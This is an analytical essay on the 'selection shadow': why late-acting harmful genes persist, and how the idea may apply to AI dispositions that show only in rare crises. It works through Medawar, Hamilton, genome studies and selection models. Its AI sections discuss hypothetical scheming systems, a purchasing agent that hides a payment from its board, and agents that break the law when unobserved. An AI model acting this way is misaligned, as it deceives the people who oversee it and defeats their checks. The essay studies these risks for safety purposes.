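# Selection on AI values that show only in rare or high-stakes situations

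## Why late-acting harmful genes persist, and how the idea carries over to AI

In the evolutionary biology of ageing, the selection shadow is the range of ages at which natural selection barely acts against a harmful inherited trait, because few carriers live that long and those who do have already had most of their offspring. Natural selection here means only that some hereditary types leave more descendants than others. Biologists use the selection shadow to explain why animals decline with age at all, and why certain fatal hereditary diseases of middle age persist.

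Similar reasoning may apply to AI. Developers, buyers and users decide which AI systems stay in use and which become the basis for new ones, and they probably judge mostly by everyday behavior. The comparison with late-acting genes suggests the hypothesis that if a system also tends to do harm in some rare, new or catastrophic situation, these people don't notice the tendency, and so it passes to later systems. This section begins with the biology, because its logic is exact and researchers have tested it against genomes.

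### Medawar's test-tubes

Peter Medawar, a British biologist, made the argument in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology*, a lecture he gave in 1951, published in 1952 and later reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*. He wanted to avoid two circular explanations of ageing. August Weismann, a nineteenth-century zoologist, had held that natural selection shortens life because worn-out individuals take up the room of sound ones, which assumes the wearing-out that needs explaining. The second explanation is that selection can no longer act directly after the child-bearing years, but the end of fertility is itself part of ageing and cannot be its cause. Medawar therefore began with things that do not age.

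Medawar imagines a laboratory with 1,000 test-tubes. Accidents destroy 10 per cent of them each month, at random and regardless of age, and the laboratory buys 100 new ones a month to replace them. After some years the stock settles at 100 tubes in their first month, 90 in their second, 81 in their third, and so on. Old tubes are scarce only because they have been exposed to accidents for longer. He then supposes that the tubes replace themselves, each producing offspring at a rate of 10 per cent a month whatever its age. Old tubes as a group still contribute little to the next generation, because there are so few of them.

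Now some tubes have a hereditary flaw that makes them break at a fixed age of x months. A new tube has probability 0.9^x of reaching that age. Its expected offspring from then on are 0.1 × (0.9^x + 0.9^(x+1) + …) = 0.9^x, compared with 1 over a whole life. The flaw therefore reduces a tube's expected offspring by a fraction equal to its chance of reaching that age. For 1,000 new tubes, the figures are as follows.

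| Age at which the flaw acts | Tubes still intact, of 1,000 | Share of expected lifetime offspring already produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 900 | 10% |
| 6 months | 531 | 47% |
| 12 months | 282 | 72% |
| 24 months | 80 | 92% |
| 36 months | 23 | 98% |
| 60 months | 2 | 99.8% |

A flaw that acts at one month would be catastrophic for the population of test-tubes, and one that acts at one year would be serious. A flaw that acts at five years hardly matters to the population, though it is just as fatal to the tube that has it. Harmful mutations keep arising at a low rate, and selection may be too weak to stop them from becoming established when the disadvantage is only a fifth of one per cent. W. D. Hamilton later gave a general mathematical account of how selection weakens with age.

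Medawar argued that anyone who studied only the tubes in everyday use would probably never be certain that the five-year flaw existed. To find it, they would have to keep some tubes safe in a padded box. He saw the tumours of old laboratory mice as an example, since wild mice almost never reach the age at which these tumours appear. But he went too far in calling senility an artefact of domestication, because Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, point to dozens of field studies that found ageing in wild animals. Few wild animals reach old age, which weakens selection, but enough do for field workers to observe ageing.

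Selection can also delay harmful effects until ages at which it acts on them only weakly. Medawar's example was Huntington's disease, a fatal hereditary disorder of the nervous system whose symptoms most often begin between the ages of 35 and 39. If the age of onset varies and the variation is heritable, people who fall ill later will on average have more children and pass on whatever delays the disease. Over many generations, onset moves towards the end of the reproductive years and stops there. Medawar's evidence was thin. He noted that onset comes later in men, who stay fertile for longer, and he admitted that he was assuming the age of onset is heritable. But the argument needs only those two conditions, and when they hold, selection favours postponing a harmful effect past the reproductive years as much as removing it.

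Later theorists have pointed out that the claim that selection must weaken with age depends on assumptions that need not hold. *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves* (Giaimo and Traulsen, 2022) presents a model without those assumptions. In that model, ageing can still evolve and remain stable, and where it does, selection weakens with reproductive age. Patterns in which selection stays level or grows with age are temporary or unstable. The weakening of selection therefore evolves along with ageing.

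### Neglect and trade-off

Mutation accumulation is the build-up of harmful mutations that bring no benefit but that selection is too weak to remove. New mutations arise in every generation, and selection removes the harmful ones that act early in life but not those that act late. Chance largely determines which harmful mutations a lineage collects. The test tubes with the five-year flaw illustrate this process.

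Pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects. In antagonistic pleiotropy, a single gene helps early in life and does harm late in life, so that selection actively favours it. The American biologist George Williams developed the idea in 1957, but Medawar's lecture already contained an example. One race of test-tubes is potentially immortal and breeds at 10 per cent a month. Another breeds at 11 per cent, but every member bursts at the age of two years. The second race grows faster. Its members would have 1.1 offspring each if they never burst, and bursting at 24 months cuts that by 8 per cent, to about 1.01, compared with 1 for the immortal race. If they burst at 22 months, the immortal race would grow faster.

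Under mutation accumulation, late harm persists because selection is too weak to remove it, and removing it would do no damage in youth. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, the harm is a side effect of something useful, so a mutant without it should do worse early on. Austad and Hoffman describe a well-studied example in the roundworm *C. elegans*, where mutations that reduce the activity of the gene *daf-2* double the worm's lifespan and cut its reproduction by roughly a fifth. When experimenters kept the long-lived worms together with ordinary ones under steady feeding, the long-lived strain was extinct within four generations.

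### Tests on genomes

Turquoise killifish are small African fish that hatch in seasonal pools. Populations from dry regions have shorter lives than those from wetter regions, even in captivity. In *Intra-species differences in population size shape life history and genome evolution*, Willemsen, Cui and colleagues (2020) sequenced fish from a dry, an intermediate and a wet area. They used genetic diversity to estimate each population's effective size, which is roughly the number of breeding fish that contribute to inheritance. The estimates were about 107,000 for the dry area, 339,000 for the intermediate area and 684,000 for the wet area. They also compared each population with two related species, gene by gene, using an index that is negative when there is an excess of slightly harmful variants. Against the closer relative, the median was −0.17 in the short-lived dry population, and −0.02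 and −0.01 in the other two. In the dry population, the genes under the weakest selection included an unusual number from pathways involved in cancer and neurodegeneration.

Mutation accumulation fits these results. The chromosome regions that earlier breeding experiments had tied to lifespan showed no clear sign of positive selection, and the populations mature at similar speeds, whereas antagonistic pleiotropy would suggest that the shorter-lived fish mature faster. Willemsen and colleagues do not rule out some trade-offs, and say they may have lacked the statistical power to detect them. The clearest difference between the populations is their size, and harmful variants of every kind spread more easily in a small population through drift, meaning chance changes in how common a variant is. The comparison therefore shows what weak selection does to a genome, but is less direct evidence that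 selection is weaker on genes that act late.

In *Molecular evolution and the decline of purifying selection with age*, Cheng and Kirkpatrick (2021) compared genes by the age at which they are most active in humans, mice, fruit flies and a malaria mosquito. In all four species, the ratio of protein-altering variants to harmless "silent" variants was higher in late-active genes than in early-active ones, by amounts ranging from 12 per cent in humans to more than 125 per cent in the mosquito. However, age of activity explains at most 6 per cent of the differences between genes.

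Other groups have tested the same prediction on more species and tissues. Turan and colleagues, in *Molecular footprint of Medawar’s mutation accumulation process in mammalian aging*, had already examined 66 sets of data on gene activity in mammals and found the pattern in brain, liver and lung, though not in muscle or heart. Yıldız, İzgi and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow*, extended it to chickens, killifish and fruit flies. They also found it within single types of mouse cell, which answers the concern that the pattern merely reflects a different mix of cells in old tissue. They discuss a telling exception as well. In the queens of one ant species, the genes more active in old age are better preserved, and these queens reportedly do not lose fertility as they age. This fits the theory, which predicts no selection shadow where reproduction does not decline with age.

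Researchers still dispute how much of ageing each process explains. Austad and Hoffman argue that trade-offs are common and perhaps universal, because researchers who looked for them seriously have usually found them. For example, 65 per cent of the yeast strains that live longer after losing a single gene do worse than ordinary yeast in direct competition. They add that random accumulation should give each lineage its own set of faults, whereas mutations in the same insulin-signalling pathway lengthen life in both worms and flies. But their evidence relies on laboratory searches for single mutations with a large effect on lifespan, which would tend to miss the many small late-acting faults that the genome comparisons pick up. Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues (2024), in *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging*, stress that the processes are not mutually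 exclusive. Melike Dönertaş and Linda Partridge make the same point in a recent review, according to the Leibniz Association's *In the shadow of selection* (2026).

### Genes that wait for a situation

A gene can escape selection for reasons other than acting late in life. Medawar remarked in a footnote that the time at which a gene "acts" does not matter until the gene makes a visible difference. Mice are born naked, so a gene for coat colour can affect a mouse's fortunes only once its coat has grown. Similarly, a gene whose effect shows only in a drought or famine is exposed to selection only in generations that have one, which may be few.

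The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives and divides as single cells while food lasts. When food runs out, the cells gather into a many-celled body in which some die to form a stalk and others become spores. Many generations of solitary life pass between gatherings. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues, 2019) compared the genomes of 67 wild strains and identified 1,650 genes with more than 90 per cent of their activity in the social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did.

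The researchers tested whether conflict between cells over which ones become spores could have produced this pattern. If the conflict were an arms race, successive winning variants should have spread through the population and left little variety. If selection had favored several rival strategies at once, it should have preserved variety in the protein-changing parts of the genes without affecting the silent parts. Variety was higher in both parts, as expected if selection were weak. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that generations in which these genes are inactive most likely weaken selection on them. They call this the Red King process, after the sleeping character in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

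A gene may also be active in some individuals and silent in others. In *Neutral and adaptive explanations for an association between caste-biased gene expression*, biologists who study social insects argue that in species with several body forms, a gene that works in only one form undergoes direct selection in only part of the population, so mildly harmful variants build up in it faster. J. David Van Dyken and Michael Wade have derived a formula for how much selection weakens. A model in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* describes an opposing effect. When a rarely used trait shares its genes with traits in constant use, selection on the everyday traits protects the rare one from decay, and this protection matters most for traits that appear least often.

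### From genes to AI systems

This conditional version of the shadow is the one that matters for AI, because AI systems do not age as animals do. They may, however, have a *disposition*, a stable tendency to act in a certain way when a certain kind of situation arises. *Expression* is behaviour that shows the disposition, and it happens only in that kind of situation. The *expression frequency*, φ, is the fraction of deployments, or of periods, in which the situation arises. *Selection* is any process by which people keep, copy, buy or build upon some AI systems more than others because of how they behave. The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportion by which a system's future spread falls when people see the disposition expressed and hold it against the system.

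| In biology | For AI systems | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Population: the living members of a species | The AI systems in service at one time | A single model may run as a vast number of identical copies |
| Copying: parents pass on genes | A successor takes over weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data or methods | Inheritance may be exact, partial, or borrowed from a rival's system |
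| Mutation: random change in DNA | Change that comes with new training, some of it unintended | Developers aim their changes |
| Generation: parents to offspring | One round of replacement, in which successors take over from current systems | Developers can also alter a system that is already in service |
| Expression: a gene's effect shows in the body | A disposition shows in behaviour | The trigger is a situation, seldom an age |
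| Death: accidents remove the carrier before the gene acts | Retirement removes the system before the situation arises | Owners choose when to retire a system, often for reasons of cost or performance |

The last row of the table shows how a fault could be passed down a *model lineage*, a line of AI systems in which each inherits weights, data or methods from the one before. If the situation that triggers a disposition arises on average once in ten years, and each system stays in service for one year, about nine in ten systems will retire without encountering that situation, having already passed their traits to a successor. The arithmetic is Medawar's, except that systems are lost to obsolescence rather than breakage. The *revelation lag* is the time between a system's release and the discovery of a harmful disposition in it. When the lag is longer than a generation, successors inherit the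 disposition before anyone discovers it. Two systems may also behave alike under usual conditions but differently when conditions change. Biologists call such hidden differences *cryptic variation*.

Some of the differences between genes and AI systems, though not all, would make selection against late-appearing harms even weaker for AI. A late-acting gene harms the animal that carries it, so the harm automatically affects the gene's own chances of being passed on. An AI system that misbehaves mostly harms others, and its prospects suffer only if people notice, trace the harm to the system and act on it. There may also be few separate AI lineages, since many products can share one underlying model. If killifish are any guide, that gives chance a larger role in which traits persist, though the figures from the fish should not be applied to AI. Medawar's point about Huntington's disease also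 has a troubling counterpart, because developers who correct every failure they see may unintentionally favour systems whose failures occur where no one is looking.

Other differences would strengthen selection against rare faults in AI systems. When a gene kills one mouse, the other carriers keep breeding, whereas one well-publicised failure of an AI system can discredit every copy of it and its successors. Running many copies at once also exposes rare behaviour faster. A trigger that appears in one conversation in a million will turn up about once a day in a system that holds a million conversations a day, although somebody still has to recognise the result as a fault. Large numbers help much less with situations that are rare for the whole world, such as a financial panic or a war, because no copy meets the situation until it happens, and then all of them may.

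The largest difference between evolution and AI development is that developers can look ahead. No natural process screens young animals for diseases they will develop later in life, but developers can test a system for a disposition before anyone relies on it by staging the kind of crisis in which it would show. A developer who could stage every relevant crisis convincingly would leave no values in the selection shadow, where selection is weak or absent.

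## Who selects AI dispositions: training, developers, buyers and users

Training, developers, buyers and users all affect which AI dispositions last. Training rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour. Developers then decide whether to release the system, sometimes after staging a crisis to test it. Buyers decide whether to pay for it, users decide whether to keep using it, and developers decide which system to build on next. Each of these decisions is based on a different sample of the system's behaviour.

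### Five points of selection

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to order its supplies. The developer wants the agent to act as the company's directors would wish, but training has given it a disposition to do whatever the most senior person in the conversation wants. Nobody could tell the difference on an ordinary day, though it would show if the chief executive asked the agent to hide a payment from the board.

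**Training reward.** Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The system attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training changes the system's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In its simplest form the change is

Δθ ∝ Σₓ p(x) · E[ r(x, a) · ∇ log π(a | x) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a situation, p(x) for its share of the training situations, a for an action the agent tries, r for the score, and π(a | x) for the probability that the agent takes action a in situation x. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely, and E is an average over the actions tried. If no training task involves a concealed payment, p(x) is zero for that situation, and it adds nothing to the sum. But the agent uses the same weights in every situation, so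 each update also changes what it would do about a concealed payment, even though that behavior is never scored. Graders also score only what the agent did, so an agent that orders the right paper for the wrong reason gets full marks.

When developers decide whether to release a system, they know more about it than anyone else does. They have test results, staff reports and training records, and they can stage situations that training left out. They can also examine the weights, although nobody can yet reliably read a system's dispositions from them. But they have not seen how the system behaves in situations that testers did not think of or could not stage convincingly.

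Buyers choose an AI product using its price, a demonstration, published test scores, other customers' opinions and perhaps a trial. A month's trial of a purchasing agent covers only that month's orders, so it may not include any rare or high-stakes situations. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists being useful and merely appearing useful as separate traits that make a product more likely to be adopted. A buyer can tell them apart only if a situation comes up in which they lead to different behaviour.

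**Continued use.** Users watch a system for the longest time and in the most varied conditions, so they are the most likely to see rare behavior, but their attention fades. In a speculative story by Hendrycks about the coming years, overseers check AI output carefully at first, then remove the checks for efficiency after months or years without a correction. A thousand correct orders are good evidence that the next order will be correct but almost no evidence about the concealed payment, yet the company stops checking because of them.

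When developers build on an existing system, they choose which weights, data and methods to keep mostly by performance and cost, and the system's dispositions carry over unexamined. Hendrycks points out that something carries over even when developers train a system from scratch, because they reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. Traits can also spread between companies. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI firms' borrowing from one another to gene transfer between unrelated bacteria. Through such borrowing, a product could acquire a disposition that its own buyers and users had no part in selecting.

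All five rounds of selection draw mostly on everyday work, so together they examine an agent less thoroughly than they would if each drew its situations independently. If concealed payments never come up in training, tests, trials or use, the agent passes every round without being tested on how it handles them.

### The behavioral selection model

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a general account of this process, called the behavioral selection model, in late 2025. Under this model, an AI system will tend to have the motivations whose resulting behaviour gets those motivations selected. A motivation here is any pattern of computation inside the system that steers its actions. It is selected if it continues to shape what the system does once in use, whether because training reinforced it or because developers kept the system that had it.

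Systems with very different motivations can do well by this standard. A system might care about the score itself, or about whatever else gets it selected. It might have some unrelated long-term aim and behave well to gain influence later, which researchers call scheming. It might have no single aim, only a patchwork of habits that together produce high-scoring work. A system with the motivation the developer intended may do equally well, unless the graders make mistakes that a less scrupulous system can exploit. The purchasing agent could have any of these four motivations.

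| Motivation | Routine order | False invoice, planted as a test | Chief executive wants a payment hidden from the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as the directors would wish | Buys correctly | Reports it | Refuses and tells the board |
| Earn the highest score | Buys correctly | Reports it | Depends on who it thinks is grading |
| Gain influence for a later aim | Buys correctly | Reports it | Does whatever strengthens its position |
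| Patchwork of habits, including pleasing the person who asks | Buys correctly | Reports it | Probably hides the payment |

Selection on the first two situations cannot separate the four rows, however many times the developer repeats those situations. The model therefore predicts only that behaviour absent during selection will come from some motivation that did well in other situations, and something other than selection must determine which one.

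One candidate is what the system learned from text before any reward-based training. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge and have no drive of their own towards self-preservation or dominance. He borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an inner test that stands in for natural selection. An animal's sense of taste, for example, makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. If a language model has picked up something similar from centuries of writing about fraud, loyalty and disaster, it could behave well in a crisis that its training never included, without anyone having selected against the bad disposition.

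The human writing that models learn from also contains many villains. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that much apparent deception by language models comes from their skill at continuing a story, so a model placed in a tale about a rogue AI will write as a rogue AI would. He offers this as reassurance, because it suggests the model has no hidden aims, but it is less reassuring for rare situations. Real crises are dramatic and fiction has covered them thoroughly, so a model may respond to one as it would to a story. A payment hidden from the board, for example, is a familiar opening for a thriller, and a model that continues the plot could do the same harm as one acting from a motive.

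The other candidate is spillover from behaviour that selection did reward. As the previous section mentioned, selection can preserve a trait because it shares genes with something in constant use. Shared weights allow the same in AI. Rewarding a model for honesty about invoices may also teach it to be honest about hidden payments, but rewarding it for deferring to customers may teach it to defer to a dishonest one. How far training in one situation carries over to another is an empirical question that the behavioral selection model does not settle.

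### Hendrycks and the three conditions

Researchers disagree about whether market competition exposes AI systems to natural selection in the full biological sense. In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin stated the usual conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, because there will be many of them with different goals and abilities, new ones will copy, modify or imitate old ones, and some will spread faster than others. Natural selection usually produces selfishness, so he expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

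His mechanism works through competition between firms and between armed forces. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second may break the law only rarely, but when doing so would help and nobody would notice, it does better than the first, and so does its owner. Companies then adopt more agents like it because of the results.

In this case, which is a serious possibility, selection *favours* a disposition that seldom shows, because buyers can see the profit but not the lawbreaking. But competition can favour a disposition only if it affects results. If no chief executive has ever asked the purchasing agent to hide a payment, its readiness to do so has earned nobody anything. Such a disposition meets two of Lewontin's conditions, since it varies between systems and passes from one to the next, but it makes no difference to how fast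 they spread. Like the neglected mutations of the previous section, it spreads or disappears by chance, or along with some trait that does affect results.

Hendrycks's argument implies that a breeder cannot select against a trait that has never been seen, and that competition may reward some traits breeders would reject if they saw them. It does not follow that unseen dispositions will be selfish. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that the weak scruples that give a small advantage every day are the same ones that fail in a crisis.

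Hendrycks also expects AI generations to become very short, so that AIs could evolve through an enormous number of generations within a human lifetime. This gives selection more chances to act on traits that show in daily use, but for a disposition triggered by a war or a financial panic, it only lengthens the revelation lag, because more generations pass before the disposition shows.

### Domestication

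Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this, because the conditions are a bare minimum that real cases satisfy to very different degrees. They use philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully traits are copied and how smoothly small changes lead to small differences in success. They consider AI development a marginal case because companies replace whole designs in leaps, ideas cross freely between lineages and, most importantly, people with foresight decide what to vary and what to keep.

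They therefore propose domestication as a better comparison. Breeders control which dogs reproduce, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. Likewise, people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and sell; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting its rivals in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They caution that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since some dogs are bred to fight and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

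The argument relies on visible signs, so it works well only for traits that show. A breeder removes a dog that bites but does nothing about one that would bite only in a burning house. Boudry and Friederich quote the passage in which Darwin contrasts human with natural selection, including his remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Darwin was making a point about nature's greater power, but his remark also implies that breeders cannot select for or against rare dispositions that have not shown.

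Boudry and Friederich's best available reply is that breeders can use foresight. They note that aircraft designs improve partly by trial and error and partly because engineers understand aerodynamics. An engineer can reject a wing that theory predicts would break in a storm no aircraft has yet met. Similarly, a breeder can select against a trait never seen, but only if the breeder understands the mechanism well enough to foresee the trait or the trait reliably accompanies a visible one.

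Neither condition is secure for present AI systems, and Boudry comes close to conceding this for the first. In *What Does AI Want?*, he agrees that selectors will probably be able to judge AI only by its surface, and that this carries some risk. He says AI development may be a return to older kinds of engineering, in which people selected what worked without understanding why.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that a clever system might work out what its selectors want and hide everything else. They answer that such a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the argument may assume what it sets out to prove. For the process to count as Darwinian, deceit would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it.

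This is a fair reply to Hendrycks's particular claim, but they acknowledge that the more general worry remains, since they do not rule out catastrophes from deceptive AI that involve no gradual build-up. Under the behavioral selection model, no build-up is needed. A scheming motivation only has to arise once, by whatever route, and its behaviour will then pass selection as well as honest behaviour does. The model does not address how likely such a motivation is to arise.

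### Evolvable AI

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human direction.

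Boudry agrees that the second kind would be dangerous but disputes how close it is. The two sides also disagree about breeding. In passages Boudry quotes from their paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farm animals are a poor guide to AI, because people bred them for traits such as the taste of milk, which hardly affect whether anyone can control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does affect control. They add that selection acts at several stages, so later stages can bring back traits that earlier ones removed. For example, a firm may select for docility, after which platforms select for engagement and adversaries for the power to attack.

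Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. He says selection can be spread across many people with different tastes, as it was among the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one dangerous type. That is plausible for traits the selectors care about and can see. Varied tastes would not reveal a disposition that no selector has encountered, although varied uses might, because they would create more kinds of situations.

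Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a comment in PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in *Reply to Boudry*. They say that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Evaluators will judge the behaviour and not what produces it, which limits any test for rare catastrophic failures. They think a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. They come close to describing the selection shadow explicitly, but the reply is a short letter that argues the point without data.

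Boudry grants the point about surfaces but replies that dog breeders worked this way for millennia and did well enough without knowing any genetics or embryology. But breeders had two advantages that AI developers lack. They lived with their animals for thousands of years, through famines, fires and wars, so many rare dispositions had time to show, and a dog that turned out badly could harm only the people near it. An AI system may be retired after a year, and the harm it could do is not limited to people nearby.

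The proposed remedies deal with how AI systems reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend keeping reproduction under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable test of when a deployment has become able to evolve, so that regulators know when to intervene. Both measures would help keep human-directed breeding from becoming uncontrolled evolution, but neither would show a breeder how the systems will behave in a crisis, even if the breeder controlled every copy.

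### Can competition between imperfect systems protect users?

Hendrycks treats competition as the source of the danger. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, competition can protect users even when no single system has the right values. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each of which gives good advice but favours its sponsor's drugs. The biases cancel because every drug has one manufacturer and one company's gain is another's loss.

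In general, let u(a, y) be the user's benefit, between 0 and 1, from taking action a when the world is in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the benefit to provider i. The assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' interests, plus a constant c, stays close to the user's interest for every action and every state:

| Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

The weights wᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. In one version of the model, each provider commits to a system, and the user picks the one with the highest expected benefit to her. In any equilibrium, meaning a state in which no provider can gain by changing its system alone, she gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her. If she were getting less, she would switch to any provider that offered a perfectly aligned system. Some provider would gain by offering it, because the weighted average of the providers' interests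 follows hers, so the market would not be in equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the assumption is realistic. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then had 100 variants with reworded instructions rate the same scenarios. Measured against the original ratings, the best weighted combination of the variants had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single variant. For films, where the target was the average rating by human viewers, the error was about 75 per cent lower. A plain average did badly, so the result depends on finding good weights. In simulated markets of up to six providers, users generally did better as more providers joined.

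This is encouraging for everyday questions, but rare situations strain the assumptions in several ways. The first problem is that the guarantee concerns expected benefit. If ε is 0.01, the user may lose up to 0.02 on average. A system that serves her perfectly except in one case in a hundred, where it fails completely, loses her 0.01 and stays within the guarantee. Giving the catastrophe more weight does not help, because benefits have to fit between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe is a million times worse than an ordinary bad answer, the whole difference between good and bad ordinary answers shrinks to about a millionth, and ε would have to be smaller still for the guarantee to mean anything. The guarantee would cover every state to which the user gives some probability only if ε were exactly zero.

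The user must also know how likely each state is and how each system would respond. Collina and colleagues say that in practice she learns how a system behaves from its past responses to her and to others. Those responses show how it would handle the hidden payment only if somebody has already asked for one. The simulated markets had only three to five possible states, so they were unlikely to include a rare one.

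The assumption that biases cancel is the hardest to carry over to rare situations, although it formally covers every state. One justification for it is that each developer tries to serve the user's interest and errs in a random direction, so the errors of many developers fall on all sides of that interest. This reasoning doesn't hold in situations that no developer trained or tested for. Models trained on much the same text, or built on the same base model, may all err in the same direction there, and then no weighted average of them matches what the user wants. Collina and colleagues end by asking how anyone could audit whether a real collection of models meets their condition. For rare situations, the auditor would need to know how every model in the market behaves in a crisis that has not yet happened.

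## How strongly selection acts on a behaviour that rarely shows

An AI purchasing agent that is willing to hide a payment from the board will eventually work for a chief executive who asks it to. From then on, there is some selection against that willingness, and its strength depends on how often such requests come. Population geneticists have worked out the strength of selection on genes, first for those that act late in life and then for those that act only in some places or seasons. Their formulas are simpler for AI because a developer can copy a whole system, whereas an animal gets half its genes from each parent.

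### Hamilton's force of selection

In 1966 Hamilton, the British biologist who put Medawar's argument about age into general form, asked how much a population's growth rate would fall if a gene slightly raised the risk of death at one age, a, and at no other. Let l(x) be the fraction of newborns still alive at age x, b(x) the rate at which individuals of age x have offspring, and r the growth rate of the population. If birth and death rates at each age stay constant, then over the whole of life

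∫ l(x) b(x) e^(−rx) dx = 1

This equation ties r to the birth and death rates, so calculus shows how r responds to a small change in mortality at age a:

force of selection at age a = (1/T) · ∫ₐ^∞ l(x) b(x) e^(−rx) dx

T is the generation time, roughly the average age of parents when their offspring are born. It doesn't depend on a, so it only sets the scale. The integral over a lifetime equals 1, so the integral from a onwards is the share of a newborn's expected offspring born after age a. This share is 1 until breeding begins and 0 after the last birth. The factor e^(−rx) gives later offspring less weight in a growing population, because each is a smaller part of the larger population they are born into.

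Many biologists have written that Hamilton corrected an error of Medawar's. Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, disagrees because one of Hamilton's expressions has the same form as Medawar's, though they gave it different meanings. Medawar meant the force of selection on an individual's whole fitness at a given age, while Hamilton had one formula for mortality and another, l(a) e^(−ra)/T, for fertility. Hamilton also found that selection to postpone the onset of a lasting harm is exactly as strong as the force at the age of onset, so the two weaken together. Medawar had used postponement to explain Huntington's disease, but Giaimo adds that later research suggests genes that shift the timing of other genes are unlikely to matter much in evolution.

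Suppose the test-tubes breed at a constant rate b and break at a constant rate d. Their numbers then grow at r = b − d, so l(x) e^(−rx) becomes e^(−bx), and the force of selection at age a is e^(−ba) times its value at birth. This doesn't depend on the breakage rate, because fewer breakages leave more young tubes as well as more old ones, and the proportions stay the same. At a breeding rate of 10 per cent a month, selection on a flaw that acts at twelve months is about 30 per cent of its full strength. If the tubes breed twice as fast, the figure falls to 9 per cent.

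This is a simple case of the claim in the title of *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence*. For AI, it suggests that a fault that appears late in a system's service escapes selection because developers have already built successors on that system, and that early retirement matters less than it seems. The calculation assumes that the number of systems in use can grow freely. In a saturated market, where a new system gets a place only when an old one leaves, longer service also slows the arrival of successors and so strengthens selection on late faults.

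Both that analysis and *Senescence*, a review of when selection need not decline with age, write Hamilton's force as the share of the population at age a multiplied by the reproductive value at that age, which is what an individual still alive can expect to contribute to future generations. In models richer than Hamilton's, ecological conditions can alter either factor enough to keep selection strong late in life. The result also depends on how a mutation affects survival. Bahry (2022) points out in *Senescence, trait parameterization and (st)age-specific forces of selection* that Hamilton implicitly assumed genes multiply the chance of survival, and that a different formula follows if they add to it or subtract from it.

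### From late ages to rare situations

Late action is one of several things that weaken selection. Lahti (2009) also lists small populations, traits that an organism doesn't express in its current environment, and duplicate genes, where one copy performs the function and the other can decay without harming the organism. Filters probably weaken selection on AI models in a way similar to duplicate genes. If a filter catches a model's bad answers before customers see them, customers have no reason to reject the model for the disposition behind those answers, and the next model may inherit that disposition.

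*The Genetic Signature of Conditional Expression* (Van Dyken and Wade, 2010) gives the general result for traits that an organism expresses only sometimes. When every individual carries and passes on a gene but only a fraction φ expresses it, selection against a harmful gene falls from s to about φs.

The derivation is short. Suppose that in each generation a fraction φ of the systems with a certain disposition meet the situation that triggers it. Each of those leaves 1 − s successors for every one left by a system without the disposition. The others lose nothing. On average, a carrier leaves

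(1 − φ) · 1 + φ · (1 − s) = 1 − φs

The situation might instead be rare in time, so that all carriers meet it in a fraction φ of generations and none meet it in the rest. After t generations, the carriers have met it about φt times, and their numbers have been multiplied by (1 − s)^(φt), compared with (1 − φs)^t when the situation is rare in space. The two are almost the same when s is small, which is why Van Dyken and Wade can treat rarity in space and in time as roughly equivalent. When s is 0.5, rarity in time removes the disposition nearly 40 per cent faster on average, but with long stretches in which there is no selection against it (a crisis that strikes every copy at once is the extreme case).

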